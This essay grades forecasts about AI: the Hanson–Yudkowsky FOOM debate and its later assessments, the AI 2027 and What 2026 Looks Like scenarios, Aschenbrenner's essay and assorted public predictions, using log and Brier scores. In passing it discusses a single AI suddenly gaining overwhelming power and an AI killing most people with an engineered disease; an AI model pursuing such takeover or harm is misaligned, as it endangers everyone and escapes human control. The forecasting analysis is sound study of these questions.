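Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop tools that help improve each other, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and wanted to use its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds would do any better.

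Yudkowsky's answer was recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output makes that competitor more capable. He pictured a small team of programmers who find a few deep insights, work in a basement for a while, and produce an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

Near the start, Hanson wrote that he thought they both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented effects and, more likely than not, to arrive within a century. They disagreed modestly about which kind would come first. Hanson expected emulations, working computer copies of scanned human brains, in roughly two to six decades. Yudkowsky expected AI that people had programmed. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single programmed AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

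If the two figures were exactly 1% and 10%, Yudkowsky would score 3.3 bits for a sudden takeover, and Hanson would score 0.14 bits for an AI transition without one. Neither outcome has occurred yet, so graders have had to rely on claims the two made along the way.

Hanson's forecast was gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Based on the statistics of those jumps, he expected the next one to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. He denied only that a single project would leave everyone else behind.

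### 1a3orn's verdicts

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn graded these side claims in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). To limit cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the book, mostly chose claims that appear in it more than once, and skipped those that the next 15 years had brought little evidence about. For each claim, 1a3orn favored the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened. 1a3orn skimmed some parts, and thought the grading was more likely to have missed an important statement than to have badly misjudged one.

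Yudkowsky clearly won on Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand as logical statements. Hanson admired its size and scope, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Cyc's founder thought. Yudkowsky proposed testing an AI program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer would play as well as before. Cyc might still count, but Yudkowsky thought it would know nothing about the real world. Modern language models don't need Cyc's facts.

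Yudkowsky also won on whether programmed AI would arrive before emulations. 1a3orn treated this as a small gain, because both men had stressed how uncertain they were about dates.

Hanson won on two related questions, whether AIs could share what they learn and whether they could share improvements to their code. Yudkowsky argued that separate AIs would struggle to exchange what they had learned, because even two with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple and end up with thoughts "written in a different language". He expected improvements to an AI's code to stay local for similar reasons. If AIs can't trade knowledge or improvements, one of them can pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in many incompatible styles and then converge on a few that work, which makes sharing easier. AI did converge, first on neural networks and then largely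 on a single design, the transformer. Engineers routinely reuse one network's learned representations in another, and an improvement to transformers helps with speech, images and text.

Hanson also won the last clear verdict, which was on computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware. He gave a "rough estimate" that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". 1a3orn considers this almost exactly how modern AI began. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the boom in 2012, succeeded mainly because it ran on graphics chips. The computing that developers used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020, a total increase of about 65,000 times.

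Yudkowsky has since said that recent progress needed so much computing because of researchers' "cognitive limitations", not because of a basic fact about computer science. Even if he is right, a forecast of how AI will develop has to account for the abilities of the people developing it.

### Claims too unclear to call

1a3orn declined to pick a winner on three more claims. One was whether a well-designed AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. DeepMind's later system for *StarCraft II*, a more complex game, needed human games to get started, and developers train language models on a large share of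 everything people have written. 1a3orn would give Hanson a fraction of a point if language models turn out to matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does.

Another question was whether a few insights separate AI from human ability. Yudkowsky put the number at about ten, and elsewhere said that only one or two might be important. Hanson thought large insights were rare and most progress came from many small ones. 1a3orn found recent progress closer to Hanson's description, and cited a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the main difference was much more computing power, and that the transformer itself was a very simple idea.

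Yudkowsky has also said that he argued for general systems in the debate, and that Hanson expected developers to need separate training for each subject. He recalled pointing out that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky had claimed that a human-level AI could learn many jobs, but that claim concerns the AI's breadth, not the simplicity of its design.

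Yudkowsky now says that he erred in the same direction as Hanson, but by less, because systems turned out to be both simpler and more general than he expected. If he is right, a score that measures distance from the outcome would favour him over Hanson, but the log score might not, because the outcome still surprised him.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, but accepted that other readers could reasonably say anything from "about the same" to "much better". 1a3orn also drew a lesson about method from the fact that Hanson relied on economic ideas that had already been used to make successful predictions, while Yudkowsky relied on his own ideas, which mainly explained the past. This lesson is less secure than the verdicts, because Hanson also took at face value the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that programmed AI was many decades away, which led to some of his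 worst forecasts.

### The dissenters

Commenters objected most strongly to the verdict on sharing what AIs have learned. One was "very surprised" that it went to Hanson. Another would have given it to Yudkowsky because companies mostly train each new system from scratch, which is hard to explain on Hanson's view. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, but usually only if both began from the same partly trained network. A defender of 1a3orn replied that hobbyists were already passing GPT-4's knowledge to smaller models by training them on text GPT-4 had written.

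Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about different kinds of sharing. Yudkowsky meant AIs trading pieces of their internal knowledge, which large models from different companies still can't readily do. Hanson's economic argument depends only on knowledge reaching competitors in some form, and it can reach them through text.

Critics also disputed the verdict on computing. One commenter compared sending modern chips back to 2008 with sending only the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and thought that researchers with the paper would have got far on the hardware they had. Others replied that even by estimates favourable to Yudkowsky, computing accounts for about half of the progress, far more than he had allowed.

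Christiano had already compared the two men in May 2022, in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on overall optimism about AI, and had done unusually well on whether general engineering would beat task-specific engineering. He was especially critical of a 300-year timeline from Hanson. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability. One reported 5% in 20 years for reasoning by analogy, which would mean 400 years in total at a constant rate. Christiano gave OpenAI's model of the time ten letter puzzles of the kind this researcher studied, and it solved nine.

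In the same thread, Zack Davis pointed to a prediction of Hanson's that was unusually easy to check. Hanson had written that AI able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AI able to use random human writing, but language models able to use human writing came first.

Christiano counted Yudkowsky's forecast of a small team against him. AI projects already cost billions of dollars, and nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible to him than it had in 2008. A commenter called habryka disagreed, noting that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as counterevidence. habryka also objected that an AI could kill most people with a cheap engineered disease without its owner first becoming an economic giant. That objection supports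 Yudkowsky's fear of a sudden catastrophe, but not his forecast of who would build the AI.

### Does the winner depend on the weights?

The table collects these verdicts, with each claim worded as Yudkowsky's side would put it.

| Claim | 1a3orn | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is a dead end | Yudkowsky | Davis and Garfinkel: Yudkowsky |
| Programmed AI comes before emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | Christiano: Yudkowsky so far |
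| AIs can't easily share what they learn | Hanson | Two commenters: Yudkowsky |
| Improvements to one AI stay local | Hanson | One commenter: 1a3orn misread the claim |
| Algorithms matter more than computing | Hanson | Garfinkel: Hanson; some commenters: partly Yudkowsky |
| Human knowledge is unimportant | Unclear | One commenter: Hanson |
| A few insights are enough | Unclear, leans Hanson | One commenter: leans Yudkowsky |
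| General methods beat task-specific ones | No clear claim | Christiano: Yudkowsky |
| A small team could build it | Not graded | Christiano: Hanson |
| AI is nearer than Hanson thought | Not graded | Christiano: Yudkowsky |

Three simple ways of weighting the claims give different winners. The first counts every claim equally. The second counts the two claims about sharing as half a point each, because 1a3orn says they mirror each other. The third doubles the weight of the two claims about sharing, the one about computing and the one about the small team, because these bear most directly on whether one project could suddenly leave the others behind.

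| Weighting | 1a3orn's five clear verdicts | The same, but with shared learning given to Yudkowsky | 1a3orn's five plus Christiano's last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Hanson 3–2 | Yudkowsky 3–2 | Tie 4–4 |
| Sharing claims halved | Tie 2–2 | Yudkowsky 2.5–1.5 | Yudkowsky 4–3 |
| Takeoff claims doubled | Hanson 6–2 | Tie 4–4 | Hanson 8–4 |

Hanson and Yudkowsky each win three of the nine combinations, and three are ties. Hanson does best on whether one project would race ahead of all the others, the main subject of the debate, and Yudkowsky does best on how far and how soon AI would advance. Someone who says that either man "won" has usually chosen between those questions without saying so. One reviewer of 1a3orn's post drew a harsher conclusion, that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still seriously dispute how it turned out.

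### How much each man staked

Such points don't reflect confidence, which varied greatly between claims. Yudkowsky said about the arrival of machine intelligence, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". Hanson thought emulations were only marginally more likely than programmed AI to come first. Suppose Hanson gave programmed AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 80%. If it does come first, Yudkowsky will score about 0.8 bits more than Hanson.

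Yudkowsky granted that he couldn't rule out an AI built on huge amounts of hardware, but he clearly didn't expect one. If he gave a 15% chance that progress would depend on ever more computing and Hanson gave it 60%, Hanson gained 2 bits on him.

Cyc falls somewhere in between, because Yudkowsky was nearly certain but Hanson hedged, writing that other designs "may well work better". If Hanson gave Cyc a 40% chance of proving useful to serious AI projects and Yudkowsky gave it 1%, Yudkowsky gained 0.7 bits. On these invented but plausible numbers, Hanson's gain on computing is larger than Yudkowsky's gains on Cyc and emulations together. But if Hanson's real figure for Cyc was 80%, Yudkowsky gained 2.3 bits on Cyc alone, and his combined gains are larger than Hanson's gain on computing.

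Hanson could be just as sweeping as Yudkowsky. Davis quotes him calling it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could create human-level intelligence. Today's leading systems are much closer to that description than to Cyc. If "pure fantasy" meant 1%, a rival who gave the idea 30% would outscore Hanson by 4.9 bits if it succeeded. But Yudkowsky may not be that rival, since a commenter sympathetic to him concedes that he was dismissive of large, simple neural networks.

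Some of the most strongly worded predictions were conditional. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's improvements to itself would "definitely stay put", but only if AI projects still had completely incompatible designs, as they did in 2008. That condition no longer holds, so strictly speaking the prediction has not failed. He still deserves some blame, because he used the variety of designs in 2008 as evidence about the future even though Hanson had told him why that variety would shrink.

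Yudkowsky had also said early on that his theory was strong enough only for "loose, qualitative conclusions". He was willing to say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve. By that standard, his estimate about the desktop computer went beyond what he thought his theory could support. When he asked how surprised Hanson would be if the historical series of growth jumps failed to continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability of between a quarter and a half, so it would be only "one or two bits of surprise". Hanson had therefore fixed in advance how much he would lose if the series ended, which Yudkowsky did not do for any of his claims in the table.

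### The same claims in late 2026

None of 1a3orn's five clear verdicts has reversed since 2023, but several claims have moved.

| Claim | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyc is a dead end | Unchanged: Yudkowsky |
| Programmed AI comes before emulations | Moved further towards Yudkowsky |
| AIs can't easily share what they learn | Moved towards Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI stay local | Still Hanson, less securely |
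| Algorithms matter more than computing | Unchanged: Hanson |
| Human knowledge is unimportant | Moved towards Yudkowsky, still unclear |
| A few insights are enough | Unchanged: unclear |
| General methods beat task-specific ones | Moved slightly towards Hanson |
| A small team could build it | Moved further towards Hanson |
| AI is nearer than Hanson thought | Moved further towards Yudkowsky |

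1a3orn noted in 2023 that AIs weren't yet exchanging knowledge with each other, because none was enough like an agent to do so. Now large teams of AI agents divide up work and share their results. This is closer to Hanson's picture of a trading economy than to Yudkowsky's picture of mutually unintelligible minds, though the agents use ordinary language, which neither man had emphasised.

The claim about improvements has become harder to judge. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that modifies itself, while 1a3orn graded improvements that human researchers had made and published. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so something like what Yudkowsky described is beginning to happen. Competitors still reach similar results within months, as Hanson would expect. But the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a growing gap between those models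 and everyone else's would favour Yudkowsky.

One of the 2023 commenters favoured Hanson on human knowledge because AI systems relied on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. AI has since proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle, but the point about imitation still holds because those systems begin by learning from human writing. Companies also spend billions of dollars on practice tasks that train AI in particular skills such as programming, and researchers disagree about how far training on one skill improves the others. Yudkowsky's claim about general systems therefore looks a little weaker than it did when one round of training on text seemed to improve everything at once.

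### Garfinkel's list

The debate covers only part of Yudkowsky's record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel used older and newer examples to argue that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

Two of the examples were plain misses. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team began designing a new programming language for the project.

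The other examples depend more on the reader's own views. Garfinkel counted the foom debate as an example of overconfidence, though not yet settled. He said Yudkowsky had suggested that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in the passage he quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky wrote that this figure "doesn't sound right" except for the period after an AI already has nanotechnology. Garfinkel also objected that Yudkowsky had put the chance of doom at around 50% by the early 2010s, when the argument for it still had large gaps. He also criticized a mathematical argument for AI risk that later critics rejected, but afterwards said he might drop that example.

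Garfinkel labelled the examples "cherry-picked" in their heading and said that a full review would surely give a better impression. He thought a one-sided list was fair here because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. He later explained that he had first meant to show that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

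A commenter pointed out that the two clearest misses come from the start of Yudkowsky's career, so they can't show a pattern throughout it. Yudkowsky had also publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replied that the disavowal was mainly about how slowly Yudkowsky had come to see the danger of AI, not about how badly he had forecast technology.

### What a list of misses can show

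Such a list of misses omits the total number of forecasts. Six misses would be a poor record out of ten forecasts but an excellent one out of two hundred. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a determined reader would be to find six bad examples if the forecaster were poor than if the forecaster were good. If those probabilities are 95% and 80%, finding the examples shifts the odds toward a poor forecaster by a factor of only about 1.2, or a quarter of a bit.

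Garfinkel's best answer is that his examples are unusual. When some commenters compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he replied that very few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, and then help to found an organisation to prevent it. The old forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one about AI. Both points make the example more informative than an ordinary failed forecast, but they don't show how many forecasts Yudkowsky made in total. One commenter thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on his beliefs.

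The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a different defence. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most other thinkers have no such list of failures against them because they never made large claims. This is a good reason not to think less of Yudkowsky for raising ideas that failed, but it is a weaker excuse for his confidence in them. He could have given his warning about nanotechnology a 20% probability and been just as original, and his penalty under any proper scoring rule would have been far smaller.

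### Nearer the truth, calibrated, or worth deferring to

Much of the argument about Yudkowsky's record arises because people treat three questions as one: who was closer to the truth, who was well calibrated, and whose numbers to adopt now.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each closer to the truth on some of the claims in the debate. Garfinkel thought Hanson's side fit recent progress better, but he also thought some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

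The debate contained too few numbers to measure either man's calibration. Ngo nevertheless agreed with Garfinkel that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. A long exchange under Garfinkel's post about the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics shows how little a single case can add to the evidence. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had called it obviously correct. A physicist who agreed with him argued that, if it is true, confident supporters deserve the most credit, followed by cautious supporters, cautious opponents and, last, confident opponents.

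That ranking is right under any proper score, but the top two scores can be extremely close. A critic supposed that the evidence justified 99.9% confidence in many-worlds and that Yudkowsky had said 99.99999%. The extra confidence would raise his score by 0.0014 bits if many-worlds is true and lower it by 13.3 bits if it is false. It would improve his score on average only if the true probability were above 99.989%. Learning that many-worlds is true would hardly help anyone judge whether such certainty had been justified.

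Ngo disagreed with Garfinkel about deference to Yudkowsky. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general view of AI considerable weight, because coherent views of a new subject are rare. In Ngo's example, a project is worth funding only if certain key claims are right, and Yudkowsky gives them a 90% probability while everyone else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces a combined estimate of 20.5%, compared with 10% if he is ignored. Ngo thought this roughly twofold difference was small compared with the other uncertainties in choosing what to fund.

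Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that the factor can be enormous when people compare different causes. Preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future only if AI doesn't destroy it. The risk from AI therefore cuts the value of such work by a factor of 10,000 for someone who puts doom from AI at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, but by a factor of less than two for someone who puts it below 50%. Others in the thread thought Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95%, which would cut the value by a factor of 20.

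In Shah's example, the size of the correction for overconfidence is crucial. One common method is to shrink a forecaster's odds, for instance by taking their square root, which turns 99.99% into 99% and 95% into 81%. A stronger correction would lower both much further. To choose between corrections, an observer would need to know how often Yudkowsky's near-certain claims turn out to be true, and a few dozen disputed claims from old essays aren't enough to establish that rate.

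## Graded scenarios and public predictions

Since 2021, several forecasters have published dated claims about AI that are detailed enough to check. Some wrote scenarios, which describe the future period by period, and others made short predictions in interviews or on social media. Few attached probabilities, so graders have usually counted how many claims came true or estimated how far events have fallen behind the scenario.

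### One path among many

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and then builds AI far beyond human ability during 2027. It has two endings, and they described it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

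A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if every detail in it is likely. If it makes 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of coming true, about 18 should come true, but the chance that all 20 do is only 12%. Grading the scenario as a whole will therefore usually make the forecast look wrong, and counting the correct claims will make it look good, but neither method tests whether the author's probabilities were accurate.

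Alexander's remark allows a rough score for speed. Suppose *AI 2027* gave an 80% chance that events would run slower than its story, and a sceptic gave 99%. The sceptic scores only 0.3 bits more if events do run slower, while *AI 2027* scores 4.3 bits more if they keep up with the story. A slower pace is therefore weak evidence against the forecast in *AI 2027*, though it counts heavily against any reader who took the story as a firm prediction.

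### How fast events have followed *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the authors' story. It gives each measure a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, for example, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, less than three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so progress on this measure was slightly under half the predicted speed.

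| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising from an assumed starting level | Only about that starting level by the end of the year |

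Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo favoured averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they didn't want one subject to count for nearly half the grade. That choice is reasonable, but they explained it alongside the results, and a harsher or more generous grader could defend a different one.

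One measure received two grades because the graph the authors published with the scenario didn't match the forecast they intended. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 forecasting model in which automated coding arrived on the scenario's schedule. The published graph contained an error and showed a steeper path, and the length was growing at only 0.66 times that pace.

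The sharpest dispute was over how much AI was speeding up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the rest of the story depends on it, and pointed out that it scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in April 2025, but that the rise since then was close to what they had expected.

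In an invented example, a scenario has AI speeding up research by 30% at the start and 50% a year later, while the true figures are 11% and 33%. The true rise of 22 points is slightly larger than the predicted 20. But the final true figure is only 3 points above the scenario's starting point, so measuring from there gives a pace of 15%. That low score is fair for a reader who relied on the predicted level, but it would badly mislead one who wanted to know how fast the speed-up was growing.

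*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, graded the scenario more generously than its authors did. It reported *SWE-bench Verified* scores of 80% in August 2025 and 82% at the end of September, which it called "remarkably close" to the predicted 85%. These higher figures come from runs in which a model made several attempts and picked one, while the authors counted single attempts. The score was already 72% when the scenario was published, so even 82% covers only 10 of the 13 points of predicted improvement.

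Most of the descriptive claims about 2025 proved correct, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that specialised coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. The authors admitted that some were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025. They had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other.

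### The second grading, and a surprise

By August 2026 the estimate had risen from 65%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the story's and used 75% in their own forecasts. They had also removed expired predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores, and separated the research speed-up inside companies from the speed-up from public models. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the change in questions.

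Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters tend to question a measure only after they score badly on it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also judged its account of mid-2026 "more of a miss" than its account of the start of the year. In the scenario, China's government pulls the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but the group saw no sign of either. The scenario was right that Chinese models would trail by about six months, as one analysis put the gap at seven months.

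Revenue, by contrast, has been higher than in the story. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the story's largest company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

The measure that had been far behind the scenario then jumped ahead of it. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the measure five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

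Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% in the authors' most aggressive forecast. If METR's central estimate is right, a rival who gave it 20% scores at least 2.3 bits better than that forecast. In August the authors still judged that events were moving more slowly than in the story, but on this measure the original story may turn out more accurate than their later forecasts.

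The gradings are weaker evidence about the later part of the story. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap afterwards, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily, with no such leap, could have predicted most of what the authors have graded so far. The main exception is the research speed-up, because the leap depends on it.

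### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario covering each year from 2022 to 2026. The human grades in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* go up to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half of the 35 predictions were entirely correct, and the share that were wrong rose from one in nine for 2022 to almost one in three for 2024. Two errors in the published figures don't change this result. The totals row has 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which leaves two predictions unaccounted for, and the average grade was reported as 1.43 out of 2, but the yearly figures average to 1.34.

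The evaluator was most impressed by predictions with no obvious trend behind them, such as that AI models would earn back their training costs within about a year. Kokotajlo also estimated that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The evaluator first checked this against a model that had used less than a tenth of that, then switched to a closer match after a commenter pointed out the problem. Kokotajlo's predictions about society and industry did worse. He expected excitement about AI to fade in 2024 and chatbots to have already gained most of their eventual users.

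The evaluator spent about an hour on the grades, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some of them after a discussion with Eli Lifland, who soon afterwards became Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. An earlier review had given the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov an average of 0.82 on the same scale. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo only one to three, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence of which of them had more foresight.

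Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more argumentative forecast in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. He assumed that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about tenfold a year. Nathan Delisle audited the essay after one year and found that the evidence roughly supported that rate, though individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the trend. In March 2026 Jamie Harris found that AI revenue was $60 billion a year even on the most generous count, well short of the $100 billion Aschenbrenner had sketched. Four months later OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion, according to Todd.

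After two years, a scorecard of eight major claims from Aschenbrenner's essay had three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong claim was that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. Open models were only three to six months behind and much cheaper. A defender can answer that the best models have stayed proprietary, which is true, but the scorecard used the broader reading of the claim because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets depends on it.

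His central claim, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", will be hard to score even after 2027, because one reader could take the phrase to mean 20% and another 60%. If AGI arrives by 2027, the log scores for those two readings will differ by 1.6 bits.

### Why a hit rate is not a score

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its authors grade them publicly a year later. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial successes.

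Whether 48% is good depends on how likely the events were. The authors say that most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that someone could do well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Suppose they privately gave each prediction a 50% chance, and that partial successes count as failures. If other informed people would have given each prediction a 20% chance, the authors outscored them by 19 bits in total, which would be an outstanding result if the outcomes were independent. If those people would have given each one a 45% chance, the authors outscored them by less than a tenth of a bit in total.

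A hit rate also ignores confidence. The 69 predictions would have an average Brier score of 0.25 if each had been given a 50% probability. They would average 0.52 if each had been given 100%, because 36 of them did not fully come true. Readers can't choose between these scores because the authors stated their predictions without probabilities.

A hit rate is not a proper score, and a forecaster can get a high one by avoiding hard questions. Someone who makes only predictions that everyone considers 95% likely will be right 95% of the time and tell people nothing new. Someone who picks events that others put at 5% and correctly judges them to be 30% likely will be wrong 70% of the time, but will outscore everyone else by an average of 0.47 bits per prediction.

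Many of the State of AI Report's missed predictions were right about direction but too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened after the deadline. The report accepts these as misses on the ground that a forecast needs a deadline to be testable.

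Their results by subject were 75% for the AI industry and 38% for both geopolitics and investment, counting partial successes as half. The last two figures are not very informative because each is based on only four predictions, so one different verdict would move either figure by up to 25 points.

### Predictions made in a sentence

Most public predictions about AI are much shorter than scenarios. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who reviews such claims every year, graded 12 that were due in 2025. She judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI progress, and the other, which was her own, underestimated it.

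In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this "false in the relevant sense", because a count of lines is a poor measure of how much of the work AI has done. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was more accurate about the direction than the date. He also never said whose code he meant, and AI's share would be very different for the world's programmers than for his own company.

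Taylor graded Elon Musk's 2024 prediction of smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2025 "mostly false". She marked Gary Marcus correct for predicting that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he set with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025.

She also listed predictions that were not yet due. The table shows the status, as of 5 December, of the most general of those with deadlines in 2026.

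| Forecaster | Prediction | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Digital superintelligence in 2025, or in 2026 "for sure" | Not met |
| David Patterson | "Zero chance" of not reaching AGI that can do all jobs | Not met |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | AI is probably better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen | Not met |
| Victor Taelin, programmer | AGI, "more likely than not" | Not met |
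| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | Not met |
| Davidad, AI safety researcher | AI probably improves its own algorithms in a closed loop | Not met, though AI speeds up the work |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher | AI works alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Largely met for software |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | World-class AI mathematicians, likely within a year | Met, or a few months late |
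| François Chollet, AI researcher | The AI bubble may burst | Has not happened |
| Gary Marcus | Home robots are "all demo and very little product" | Holding |

The predictions of general superiority will clearly have failed unless something remarkable happens in the last 26 days of the year. In November, even Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, described AI that could automate all white-collar work as still to come and gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

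A hit rate would treat Patterson and Taelin as equally wrong, although they expressed very different levels of confidence. If Taelin's "more likely than not" meant 55%, his penalty under the log score is 1.2 bits. Patterson's penalty for "zero chance" is infinite, and it is still 10 bits even if a scorer caps his confidence at 99.9%.

Anthropic's official forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has reached that level in mathematics, but the forecast requires it in most disciplines. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, no other AI company seemed to have an official timeline for AGI.

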